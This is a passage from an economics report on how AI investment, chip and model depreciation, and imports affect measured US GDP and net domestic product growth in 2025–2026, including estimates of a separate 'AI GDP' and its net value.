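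But across the whole market, limited electricity can lengthen chips' lives. Brightman says that connecting a new data center to the grid takes five to seven years in many regions. If new chips can't be installed, customers have to keep renting the old ones. Some older buildings also can't supply the power and cooling that new chips need, so replacing the chips would mean rebuilding the site. Scarce power shortens chips' lives mainly where owners can easily install the latest hardware.

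Rents also depend partly on money from investors. Brightman argues that AI users pay less than the full cost of their computing, while AI companies and their suppliers absorb the losses. If investors stopped funding those losses, old chips would be the most vulnerable to falling rents. Assuming both chips have the same running costs, an A100 renting for $1.30 stops covering them after a 69 percent fall in rent, whereas an H100 renting for $2.75 can withstand a fall of 85 percent.

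### Why a shortage can raise value without adding years

Suppose an old chip will earn $4,000 next year, $2,500 the year after and $1,000 in its third and final year. Ignoring interest, it is worth $7,500. A shortage then doubles next year's earnings but is expected to end within the year. The chip's value jumps to $11,500, although its owner still plans to retire it on the same date. A year later it is worth $3,500, the same as it would have been without the shortage, so its value has fallen by $8,000 instead of $4,000.

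The rise in H100 rents during 2026 is weak evidence of a longer economic life, because a shortage extends that life only if it lasts until the chip would otherwise have been retired. National accountants would treat the resulting gain in the chip's price as revaluation, so it wouldn't reduce the depreciation subtracted from GDP. CoreWeave's contract into 2029 is better evidence, because it covers years when many people expected the A100 to be worthless.

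### A range of depreciation rates

The evidence suggests that chips lose 25 to 40 percent of their market value each year, with 30 percent as a reasonable central figure. Rents that fall by 18 to 25 percent a year imply losses in about that range, as do A100 resale prices and the comparisons between chips a full generation apart. A chip that loses 40 percent a year keeps only 5 percent of its value after six years, compared with 18 percent for a chip that loses 25 percent a year. Losses near the top of the range become more likely if the shortage ends or investors withdraw.

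When new chips get cheaper for the same performance, part of an older chip's loss in value is revaluation, which NDP does not deduct. The table shows the depreciation that remains.

| Yearly fall in the quality-adjusted price of new chips | Total loss of 25% | Total loss of 30% | Total loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% | 25% |

BEA's 34 percent depreciation rate for PCs is near the top of these figures, and the 50 percent rate that Statistics Canada lists for US computers is higher than all of them. If BEA applies either rate to AI servers, it is more likely to subtract too much depreciation for them than too little when it calculates official NDP, unless chips start losing value much faster than they have so far.

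## US growth in 2025 and 2026, before and after depreciation

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. BEA raised the figure from its first estimate of 3.4 percent, partly because companies had spent more on the AI buildout (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment was already growing at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, and investment in software at 9.6 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

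These investment figures include imported equipment and don't subtract depreciation.

### The 92 percent figure

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year. Others soon presented this as a figure for AI. A Richmond Fed article, for example, gives 92 percent as the share of growth that came from AI investment.

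According to the figures then available, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, for average growth of 1.6 percent. The share Furman calculated is about 1.5 percentage points of that, which leaves 0.1 points for the rest of the economy.

But "the rest of the economy" combines large positive and negative items. Carpinelli and colleagues report that consumer spending added 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second, an average of 1.05 points, or 66 percent of growth. Adding Furman's 92 percent for technology investment gives 158 percent, and other items, including imports, bring the total back to 100. Some of those imports were the same computers that companies were investing in. In the first quarter, computer investment grew at an annual rate of 104 percent and computer imports at 236 percent.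 Without the AI boom, both investment and imports would have been lower, so Furman's figure doesn't mean that growth would have been close to zero.

The figure also reflects a half-year of weak growth. BEA has since revised growth in those two quarters to 0.1 and 4.0 percent, according to Brown's chart. If technology investment still contributed 1.5 points, its share would now be about 72 percent. Over all four quarters of 2025, hardware and software contributed 0.8 points of the 2.2 percent average growth, or 36 percent, according to Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*.

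Furman's categories are also much broader than AI, including office laptops and payroll software. Carpinelli and colleagues note that companies invest roughly three times as much in software as in computers. His calculation is good evidence that technology spending supported demand in early 2025, but it provides little evidence of how much American output came from AI and none of how long the gains will last.

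### Subtracting imports

AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios. A Federal Reserve study found that these imports added $200 billion to the trade deficit, as Bove (2026) reports in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*.

Some well-known estimates do not allow for this. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, St. Louis Fed economists Rubinton and Patro (2026) added up the contributions of hardware, software, research and data centers and compared them with the dot-com boom. *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), a summary of rival estimates, gives their range as 0.48 to 1.30 percentage points a quarter and describes it as gross. It also lists three forecasters' import-adjusted estimates for 2025, which range from about zero to 0.5 points.

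Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from technology investment, which reduced the contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. They estimate that the net contribution averaged around 20 percent of growth over the first three quarters, although their rounded quarterly figures give a share closer to 15 percent.

The Federal Reserve note that Axios drew on, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, uses a narrower set of categories: software, data centers, power facilities and computers. It calculates the contribution of each as approximately

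contribution = share of GDP × 4 × real growth in the quarter,

where the 4 converts quarterly growth to an annual rate. (The full formula has a small correction for compounding.) For example, Rainey's annual rate of 37.4 percent for computers is 8.3 percent in a single quarter. Computer investment is about 1.25 percent of GDP, so it added roughly 0.4 points to growth in the third quarter of 2026, before imports.

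Soto and colleagues then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Some of these imports are consumer goods, which don't count as investment, so the note reduces them using the weight

w = capital goods / (capital goods + consumer goods),

calculated from total US trade in the two kinds of goods. This weight probably removes too much. The recent surge in computer imports consists largely of servers, and hardly any consumers buy servers. If so, the note subtracts too few imports and its estimates are somewhat high. They are also high because the categories include software and power equipment that have nothing to do with AI, though leaving out networking equipment works the other way.

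| Source | Period | Points of GDP growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 1.5 | – |
| Carson Group | 2025 | 0.8 | – |
| Rubinton and Patro | Quarters of 2025 | 0.48 to 1.30 | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q1 | More than 1 | 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q2 | – | 0.6 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q3 | – | 0.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | 2025 Q4 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
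| Soto and colleagues | 2026 Q1 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The first quarter of 2026 looks much stronger than the quarter before, mostly because investment added more (1.18 points, compared with 0.75). Imports also subtracted a little less (0.45 points, compared with 0.61). The net contribution of 0.73 points was 35 percent of BEA's growth estimate at the time, which was 2.1 percent. BEA has since raised that estimate to 2.5 percent, according to its *GDP Price Index* (2026). If the contribution stayed the same, its share would fall to 29 percent.

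Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI infrastructure was about 0.8 percent of US GDP, counting data-center construction, networking equipment and computer investment above the 2015–2022 trend. The contribution to growth could be much smaller than this level. If spending took three years to reach 0.8 percent from near zero, it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to demand, before subtracting imports. The estimate excludes software, which is one reason it looks small beside the gross figures in the table.

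### GDP and NDP since 2021

BEA publishes NDP along with GDP, though few news reports mention it. The next table compares growth in *Real Gross Domestic Product* with growth calculated from *Real net domestic product*, both from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database of economic statistics. All figures are annual rates in percent and predate BEA's September 2026 revision.

| Quarter | GDP growth | NDP growth |
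|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| 2025 Q2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 2025 Q3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2026 Q1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The last NDP figure comes from FRED's *Command-basis real net domestic product*, which measures what net output can buy, so it also reflects changes in export and import prices. The figure dates from April 2026, when BEA's estimate of GDP growth for the quarter it covers was 2.0 percent.

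Over the four quarters of 2025, GDP grew by 2.0 percent and NDP by 1.7 percent. The 0.3-point gap, about the same as the one Oulton found for 1995–2000, comes entirely from the two weak quarters. Depreciation grows steadily whatever the economy is doing, and FRED's *Real Consumption of Fixed Capital* shows private depreciation growing at between 3.2 and 4.2 percent throughout the year. The two measures therefore agree when GDP also grows by about 4 percent, but NDP growth falls below GDP growth when GDP stalls.

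In the last quarter of 2025, NDP fell slightly while GDP rose, as happened in the year to mid-2001. It would be wrong to read much into this, because BEA reports that government spending and exports fell that quarter, and revisions are often larger than the gap between GDP and NDP growth. One revision raised growth in the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points.

The longer record combines three FRED series, *Net domestic product*, *Consumption of Fixed Capital* and *Net domestic investment*, with GDP for 2025 from FRED's *Quick Reference Tables*. The figures are in current dollars, so growth rates here include inflation.

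| Year | GDP growth | NDP growth | Depreciation as share of GDP | Net investment as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 11.8% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| 2022 | 9.8% | 9.5% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 2023 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| 2024 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

Depreciation's share of GDP has barely moved during the AI boom, as in the 1990s, but there are signs that this is changing. FRED's *Domestic Business; Consumption of Fixed Capital, Equipment, Software, and Structures* shows business depreciation 8.9 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while GDP rose 6.5 percent in current dollars. Business depreciation rose from 10.7 to 10.9 percent of GDP over that year. Part of that increase may reflect more expensive buildings and equipment.

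### Net investment since the 1950s

Economic analyst Eric Basmajan argues that the investment boom is much less impressive after subtracting depreciation. By his figures, US net investment is only 3.8 percent of GDP, compared with 8 percent in the 1950s. The 3.8 percent figure is right for private investment. FRED's *Net domestic investment* series shows $1,248 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or 3.9 percent of GDP. Including government investment raises the total by about a percentage point.

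Gross investment averaged $6.6 trillion in 2025 according to FRED's *Gross domestic investment*, or 21 percent of GDP, but only 23 percent of it remained after depreciation. DBnomics' *Consumption of fixed capital* puts average depreciation in 1953 at $43.5 billion, which was around 11 percent of a GDP of roughly $390 billion. That share has since risen by more than five percentage points.

Very little of that rise can be due to AI, because the share was already 16.3 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Software explains much more of it. BEA depreciates software at 33 to 55 percent a year, and companies had almost none in 1953. In 2024, software depreciation was $708 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026). That is 2.4 percent of GDP, or nearly half of the increase since 1953.

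Depreciation of equipment, the category that contains AI servers, fell from 5.1 percent of GDP in 2022 to 5.0 percent in 2024. It then rose to 5.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *All Domestic Sectors; Consumption of Fixed Capital, Equipment, Transactions*. If AI servers caused all of the recent increase, they added less than 0.2 percent of GDP to depreciation. They may have added somewhat more if other equipment was depreciating more slowly.

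The shift to short-lived assets isn't the only possible reason for Basmajan's decline, and it may not be the main one. Net investment is the growth of the capital stock, so

net investment / GDP = growth rate of capital × (capital / GDP).

If private capital is worth two years of GDP, net investment is 8 percent of GDP when that capital grows by 4 percent a year, and 4 percent of GDP when it grows by 2 percent. The US economy grew by about 4 percent a year in the 1950s and by 2.1 percent in 2025, so slower growth could produce a decline as large as the one Basmajan describes even if the mix of assets had never changed. Causation could also run the other way, because a country that adds less capital tends to grow more slowly. In either case, the comparison with the 1950s mostly reflects seventy years of slowing growth and changing technology, and it is little help in judging whether AI spending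 in 2026 will last.

### How much the life of a chip matters

BEA doesn't publish depreciation for AI hardware, but it can be roughly estimated from US investment in each year and a depreciation rate.

- Willmore, writing in the trade press, put AI investment at more than $400 billion in 2025, about double the 2024 figure, which was itself double that of 2023.
- Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of data-center networking equipment goes to the United States, based on where large cloud companies spend. The estimate applies the same share to servers.
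- Carpinelli and colleagues put the server rack at about two thirds of the full cost of a new data center.

Together these imply about $45 billion of US hardware investment in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $180 billion in 2025. For 2026 the estimate uses $300 billion, midway between two rough figures. Growth in line with Vanguard's total for cloud companies' capital spending would give about $340 billion, and BEA's figure for computer investment has risen by about $260 billion since 2023. The estimate then keeps spending at $300 billion in 2027 and 2028.

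BEA's default formula converts service lives of three, four and six years into depreciation rates of 55, 41 and 28 percent a year. The estimate applies half the annual rate in the year of purchase, as BEA does, and holds chip prices constant. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Gross investment | Depreciation, 3-year life | 4-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90 | 43 | 33 | 23 |
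| 2025 | 180 | 93 | 75 | 54 |
| 2026 | 300 | 174 | 143 | 105 |
| 2027 | 300 | 243 | 208 | 159 |
| 2028 | 300 | 274 | 246 | 198 |

NDP growth depends on how much depreciation rises from one year to the next. If the chips last three years, depreciation rises by $81 billion in 2026. NDP was $25.7 trillion in 2025, so this lowers NDP growth by 0.31 percentage points. The next table repeats this calculation for every year, assuming NDP grows by 5 percent a year in current dollars.

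| Year | Points off NDP growth, 3-year life | 4-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 2026 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2027 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2028 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Depreciation of AI hardware lowers NDP growth in 2026 by two or three tenths of a percentage point. Assuming the chips last three years instead of six changes that figure by only about a tenth of a point, so much of the debate over chip lives concerns a small difference in national growth. The market evidence makes the six-year column the most plausible of the three. Its 28 percent depreciation rate is close to the central estimate that chips lose 30 percent of their market value each year, while a three-year life implies faster losses than chips have shown so far.

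By 2028 the order has reversed, and depreciation reduces growth most when chips last longest. Depreciation on short-lived chips quickly reaches its full level and stops rising, while depreciation on longer-lived chips is lower but keeps rising for several years. Looking only at growth in 2028 can therefore make short-lived chips look like the better investment, because their depreciation reduced growth in earlier years. Added up over 2025–28, depreciation reduces NDP by about 0.9 percent with a three-year life and 0.7 percent with a six-year life.

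The life of a chip matters far more for net investment. In 2026, 42 percent of hardware spending adds to the capital stock if chips last three years, and 65 percent if they last six. By 2028, those shares fall to 9 and 34 percent. With a three-year life, companies would then be spending $300 billion a year to add $26 billion of capital.

The official data fit this estimate reasonably well, though we can't use them to determine which chip lifespan is right. In the model, the reduction in NDP growth is 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points larger in 2025 than in 2024. In FRED's *Real consumption of fixed capital*, total depreciation grew by 3.1 percent in 2024 and 3.4 percent in 2025, and this acceleration lowered NDP growth by about 0.06 points. Many things other than AI could have caused a change that small.

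The assumed investment path is the weakest part of the calculation. If spending kept growing by 50 percent a year after 2026 instead of leveling off, depreciation would take 0.54 percentage points off NDP growth in 2028 with a three-year life and 0.37 points with a six-year life. Falling chip prices would reduce all of these figures, because replacing the lost value would cost less.

### What remains of AI's contribution

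The import-adjusted estimates for the four quarters of 2025 average about 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting 0.13 to 0.21 points for depreciation on AI hardware leaves between 0.1 and 0.2 points of NDP growth from AI-related investment. Carson Group's gross figure is 0.8 points, and imports account for most of the difference. The net estimate is still a little too high because the import-adjusted figures include software, but the calculation doesn't subtract software depreciation.

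On the other hand, it leaves out two things that could easily be larger than what remains. First, if Epoch AI is right about Nvidia's missing export, measured growth is too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Second, the contribution of investment excludes what the servers produce once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at list prices, with running costs of about $0.2 million. They conclude that services from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the spending on them did.

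That conclusion relies on list prices, nearly full use and sales mainly to final buyers, but it has some margin for error. A rack that earned half the lowest list price and stood idle 30 percent of the time would still bring in about $2.1 million a year after running costs. First-year depreciation on the $3 million of hardware would be only $1.65 million, even if the full three-year rate applied from the day of purchase.

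These services are already part of measured GDP, but the accounts don't list them separately. Carpinelli and colleagues looked for them in the output of technology industries, which added 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. Both figures are slightly higher than the import-adjusted ones for investment. These industries also do much work unrelated to AI, so their output is an upper limit on AI's direct contribution.

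## AI GDP: measuring AI as a sector of its own

The US national accounts have no line for AI, as the BEA paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* acknowledges. AI spending appears under software, cloud computing, professional services and other headings, mixed with unrelated work. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a plan by Britain's Office for National Statistics to bring this spending together in one account that follows the usual national accounting rules. *Counting AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, proposes separate entries for AI capital and AI services.

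Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, calculate a GDP for AI alone. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research in his academic role.) They estimate that US AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025 and had grown more than 2,600 percent in a year, adjusted for quality. This is the strongest case that official figures understate AI.

### The AI island

Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every AI data center and research lab stands on an island with no people of its own. The island imports electricity, chips and human labor, and exports AI services to the rest of the economy. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. They calculate this in six steps:

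1. They estimate how many hours each type of accelerator worked, using projections of data centers' electricity use and the power each type draws.
2. They multiply those hours by the rent for each type. This values US computing power for AI at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assign half to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users.
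4. They count training as investment in "model capital", much as the national accounts already treat research and development.
5. They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing power behind them. The markup covers the return on owning the model and the software around it.
6. They subtract imported electricity and labor. Chips and buildings count as both investment and imports, so they cancel.

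| 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor in data centers | −0.4 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

AI GDP was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025, and it grew by 145 percent in current dollars. Most of the entries behind these figures are imputed, including $164 billion that was not observed as sales. The equal split between training and inference rests on anecdotal evidence because companies don't publish their own splits. A separate estimate based on chip sales gives a broadly similar total amount of computing.

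There are two reasons to treat these estimates with caution. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent of each chip model constant over time, although H100 rents fell steeply between 2023 and 2025. This probably understates the price of computing in 2023 and overstates how fast computing grew in dollars. The training figure also seems high compared with what is known about individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 billion on research computing in 2025, so Google, Meta, xAI and everyone else would have to account for nearly $100 billion.

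### Prices that fall 94 percent a year

The very high growth rates come from the price indexes. For AI services, Korinek and McKelvey use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They group models by benchmark performance and track the lowest price per token in each group. That price fell by 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as much useful output (35 divided by 2.2), a price fall of 94 percent.

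Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying that by 16 gives a 39-fold increase in inference output. For training, physical computing power tripled, and better algorithms are estimated to reduce the computing needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year, so output grew about ninefold. Real AI GDP, which combines the two and subtracts the slower-growing imports, grew by 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025.

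The training adjustment has independent support. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, cite a newer estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. The 94 percent figure is less certain. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, study the same marketplace and find that the quality-adjusted price of a token falls by 71 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much each year, and inference output grows about eightfold instead of 39-fold. Allowing for longer answers would reduce that growth further. The estimates probably differ partly because Zhang and colleagues weight models by usage, while Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each group, which may have few buyers.

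### What official growth may be missing

Even eightfold growth is far beyond anything in the official price indexes. Korinek and McKelvey write that statistical agencies regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional. The agencies have been too cautious before. Korinek and McKelvey cite research showing that official indexes missed much of the fall in semiconductor prices, and that leaving out mobile phones made measured telephone inflation about 2.3 percentage points a year too high.

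Their method also captures free services. If a company gives away a chatbot, it records no sales from it, but the chips running the chatbot still use electricity and so count toward AI GDP. The case for rapid growth does not depend entirely on price indexes, since US computing power for AI rose from the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey argue that technologies such as better semiconductors and free websites made people more productive, so human time limited how much these technologies could add to the economy and how much the statistics could miss. That limit weakens if AI replaces human labor instead of assisting it. AI prices might also stop falling so quickly once buyers compare them with wages instead of with the prices of last year's models. The growth in AI capacity could then show up in ordinary GDP quite suddenly.

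As an upper bound, they calculate that passing all of the quality improvement through to final output would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. The bound is loose because it depends heavily on which year's prices are used. AI GDP was about 0.35 percent of US GDP in 2024, so if it grew by 2,658 percent, it would add 9 points at 2024 prices but less than 1 point at 2025 prices. BEA's formula averages the two.

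Valued at 2023 prices, real AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy produces. Buyers paid a tiny fraction of that, and they would not have bought so much at the old prices. The economics blog Conversable Economist notes that adjusting for quality measures what companies produce, but extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain level.

Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this. They write that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, that they know little about AI companies' profit margins, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They don't claim that mismeasurement is large enough today to change headline GDP materially. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on US productivity has been small so far. A faulty price index for AI affects GDP mainly where AI services are sold to final buyers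 or count as investment, since GDP doesn't count intermediate inputs separately.

### Subtracting the depreciation of chips

AI GDP is a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract depreciation. It leaves out the price of new chips, but it values computing at rental prices, which have to cover the chips' loss of value. About $207 billion of the $219 billion in computing remains for the owners of the chips and buildings after the costs of electricity and data-center labor.

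Suppose investors require a 15 percent annual return and the equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year. If rents exactly match user cost, each dollar of equipment earns 40 cents a year, of which 25 cents replaces lost value. Five eighths of the $207 billion, or $129 billion, would then be depreciation. Subtracting it would reduce AI GDP from $251 billion to $121 billion.

This illustration probably subtracts too much depreciation. Earnings of $207 billion, at 40 cents per dollar of equipment, imply equipment worth $517 billion, but rough estimates of US investment in AI hardware for 2023 to 2025 total only $315 billion, before any depreciation. Including buildings would narrow the gap but not close it. More likely, chips earned much more than 15 percent during the shortage, and earnings above user cost don't replace lost value. Applying a six-year life directly to the hardware investment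 gives depreciation of $54 billion in 2025.

Part of the 25 percent yearly loss may also be revaluation. If new chips with the same performance become 10 percent cheaper each year, depreciation is only about 17 percent, and the amount to subtract falls from $129 billion to $86 billion.

### How fast a trained model loses its revenue

The AI sector's other asset is its trained models. Korinek and McKelvey count $110 billion of training as investment but don't subtract any loss of value on earlier models. Zhang and colleagues provide the first measured depreciation rate for such models. They reconstructed weekly OpenRouter records of each model version's token volume and price from 2024 to 2026 and combined them with benchmark results.

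A model version has fixed weights, so it answers a question as well two years after release as on the first day, and any decline in its value is obsolescence. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 versions that were in the top tenth for capability when they were released. After the first four weeks, when customers adopt a new model, the typical version lost half of its share of the platform's revenue within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year.

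Prices contributed almost nothing to a model's loss of share, because developers rarely change them after release. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reached 18 percent of revenue but was below 1 percent a year after launch. Rivals released 74 models of comparable or better quality during its life.

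Depreciation rates based on service lives would be much lower. Developers keep a version available for a median of 16 months, but its share has fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak by the time they announce its retirement, after about 11 months. BEA's rates are lower still, at 33 to 55 percent a year for software and roughly 16 to 22 percent for research and development in the relevant industries.

The 96 percent rate may not apply to all AI use. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and Carollo and colleagues describe them as sophisticated, heavy users of AI. Large companies with negotiated contracts aren't in the data, and they probably switch more slowly. The speed of switching also varies by task. A leading version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but doesn't fall during the first year in translation. Programming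 accounts for half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it largely determines the average.

### Why revenue shares and not dollars

For the 28 leading versions still on sale a year later, median revenue on the platform was only 8 percent lower in dollars, because the platform's total revenue had grown about twelvefold.

Zhang and colleagues use market shares because depreciation is a comparison of assets of different ages on the same date. Suppose a new version takes 10 percent of a $100 million market and earns $10 million. A year later the market is worth $1.2 billion, and the version's share has fallen to 0.8 percent, so it earns $9.6 million. A new version that takes 10 percent of that market earns $120 million. The old version earns 92 percent less than the new one, and this difference is the depreciation. Market growth raised the earnings of both, and national accountants would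 record that as revaluation.

The argument is sound, but whether a model repaid its cost depends on its revenue in dollars. The platform's figures overstate how well that revenue held up, because the platform's own revenue grew much faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If the market had grown only as fast as those companies, the typical version's revenue would have fallen 67 to 78 percent in its first year.

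Comparing old and new versions on the same date gives somewhat slower depreciation for leading models, up to about 94 percent a year. Even this comparison omits old versions that were no longer available.

Korinek and McKelvey measure training in efficiency units, whose price falls by about 65 percent a year. Applying a 96 percent depreciation rate to those units would count the same improvement twice, as BEA once did with PCs. Even after removing the price decline, an old model loses about 89 percent of its value in a year (0.04 divided by 0.35 leaves 0.11).

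### When a better rival causes the loss

When customers leave for a better model, the old model's developer loses money, but society still has a working model. Suppose an old model provides services worth $100 million a year to its users. If a rival releases a new model that provides the same users with services worth $130 million a year, and they all switch, the old model's owner loses all its income from the model while society gains $30 million a year.

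A measure of lasting gains should still subtract the old model's lost value. The new model's $130 million includes $100 million of services that users already had, so only $30 million is new. The deduction is correct for the country as a whole, even though only the developer that lost its customers is worse off.

Market values may miss part of the gain, however, because users don't pay for all of the benefit they receive. Zhang and colleagues compare two effects of a small improvement in one AI model. The improvement takes profit from rivals, which is no gain to society, and it gives users benefits that the developer can't charge for. If developers set prices as Zhang and colleagues assume, the first effect is 74 percent as large as the second. With other estimates of how strongly buyers respond to prices, the figure ranges from 15 to 89 percent. On these figures, society gains more from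 an improvement than the developer does, so competition leads to too little investment in AI models.

That conclusion assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response, although a simulation that lets them respond supports it. Zhang and colleagues also had no good natural experiment for measuring how buyers respond to prices. Their result still makes it harder to dismiss spending on replacement models as waste. Much of the benefit may reach users as better service for the same price, which neither AI GDP in current dollars nor its net version would measure.

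### Versions and the capability behind them

Training a model also leaves the developer with data, methods and infrastructure for the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate how fast this underlying capability loses value by following developers whose new release put them further ahead of the leading group. Their lead then shrank at a rate equivalent to 39 to 50 percent a year. This estimate is much less precise than the one for versions, and the extra revenue from such a release did not measurably decline within a year.

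If spending grows at a continuous rate g and versions depreciate at a continuous rate d, net investment is again g/(g + d) of gross investment. A loss of 96 percent a year corresponds to a continuous depreciation rate of 3.2. If spending on versions grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 to 1.0 (65 to 172 percent a year), net investment is between 0.5/3.7 and 1.0/4.2 of gross investment, or about a seventh to a quarter. The rest replaces obsolete versions.

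No developer reports how its spending is split between building one version and building lasting capability. The next table applies both depreciation rates to Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $110 billion for training spending in 2025. It uses their growth rate for that spending, 142 percent a year, and a continuous depreciation rate of 0.6 for capability. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Share of training that builds versions | Depreciation of models | Net investment |
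|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86 | 24 |
| 50% | 65 | 45 |
| 10% | 48 | 61 |

If all of the spending goes into model versions, official depreciation rates for software and research would understate depreciation by $50 billion to $70 billion in 2025. That is 0.2 to 0.3 percent of US NDP, similar in size to the likely error from getting the life of AI chips wrong.

### An illustrative range for net AI GDP

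Subtracting depreciation on both chips and models is not double counting, even though part of the cost of training a model is wear on the chips. If a chip loses $100 in value while training a model, AI GDP includes that $100 in the value of the new model. Subtracting the chip's depreciation cancels it, leaving the island no richer or poorer. When the model later becomes obsolete, its $100 of value is lost too, and a second deduction records that loss.

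The next table combines the estimates, in billions of dollars for 2025. The figures are illustrative because several of the assumptions behind them are little more than guesses.

| Case | AI GDP | Depreciation of chips | Depreciation of models | Net AI GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deductions | 251 | 129 | 86 | 36 |
| Middle | 251 | 86 | 65 | 100 |
| Small deductions | 251 | 54 | 48 | 149 |

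The first case assumes that chips earn only their user cost and that all training builds short-lived versions. The middle case removes revaluation from the depreciation of chips and divides training equally between versions and lasting capability. The last case uses actual hardware spending with a six-year life and assumes that 90 percent of training builds lasting capability. The evidence on hardware favors the lower deductions for chips. The evidence on models is too limited to choose among the assumptions about training, so net AI GDP was probably between $100 billion and $150 billion, or 40 to 60 percent of the gross figure, and could have been lower.

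If depreciation is a constant share of AI GDP, the net figure also grows by 145 percent a year in current dollars, and Korinek and McKelvey would still be right that the sector is growing extraordinarily fast. But that share stays constant only while spending keeps growing at the same rate. If developers held training spending at $110 billion a year, the depreciation of short-lived versions would approach the full $110 billion within about a year. With chip depreciation still at $129 billion, net AI GDP in the first case would fall from $36 billion to $12 billion, while the gross figure would stay the same.

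## Growth forecasts and the life of AI chips

Forecasts of AI-driven growth also depend on how long chips last. A shorter life raises forecasts based on companies' investment plans, though it may lower others.

### Inferring productivity from spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works out how much more productive AI must have become to justify what companies are spending on it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023. Their actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion.

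The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is capital and z is productivity. Companies buy capital until the last dollar of it earns only its user cost. For AI capital this is 40 cents a year, made up of a 15 percent required return and 25 percent depreciation. Under this rule, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to z, so when productivity doubles they want twice as much. Wachter and Wachter then infer the size of the jump in productivity, J, in three steps:

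1. Before the boom, companies only replaced what they lost to depreciation. Spending of $155 billion at a depreciation rate of 25 percent implies a stock, K₀, of $620 billion.
2. Productivity jumps, and companies want J times as much capital. Over four years they replace a year's depreciation on the old stock (dK₀), enlarge the stock by (J − 1)K₀, and replace three years' depreciation on the larger stock (3dJK₀).
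3. These amounts must add up to $2,452 billion, which gives

J = (2,452/K₀ + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d) = 2.7.

After 2027, the model allows for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.
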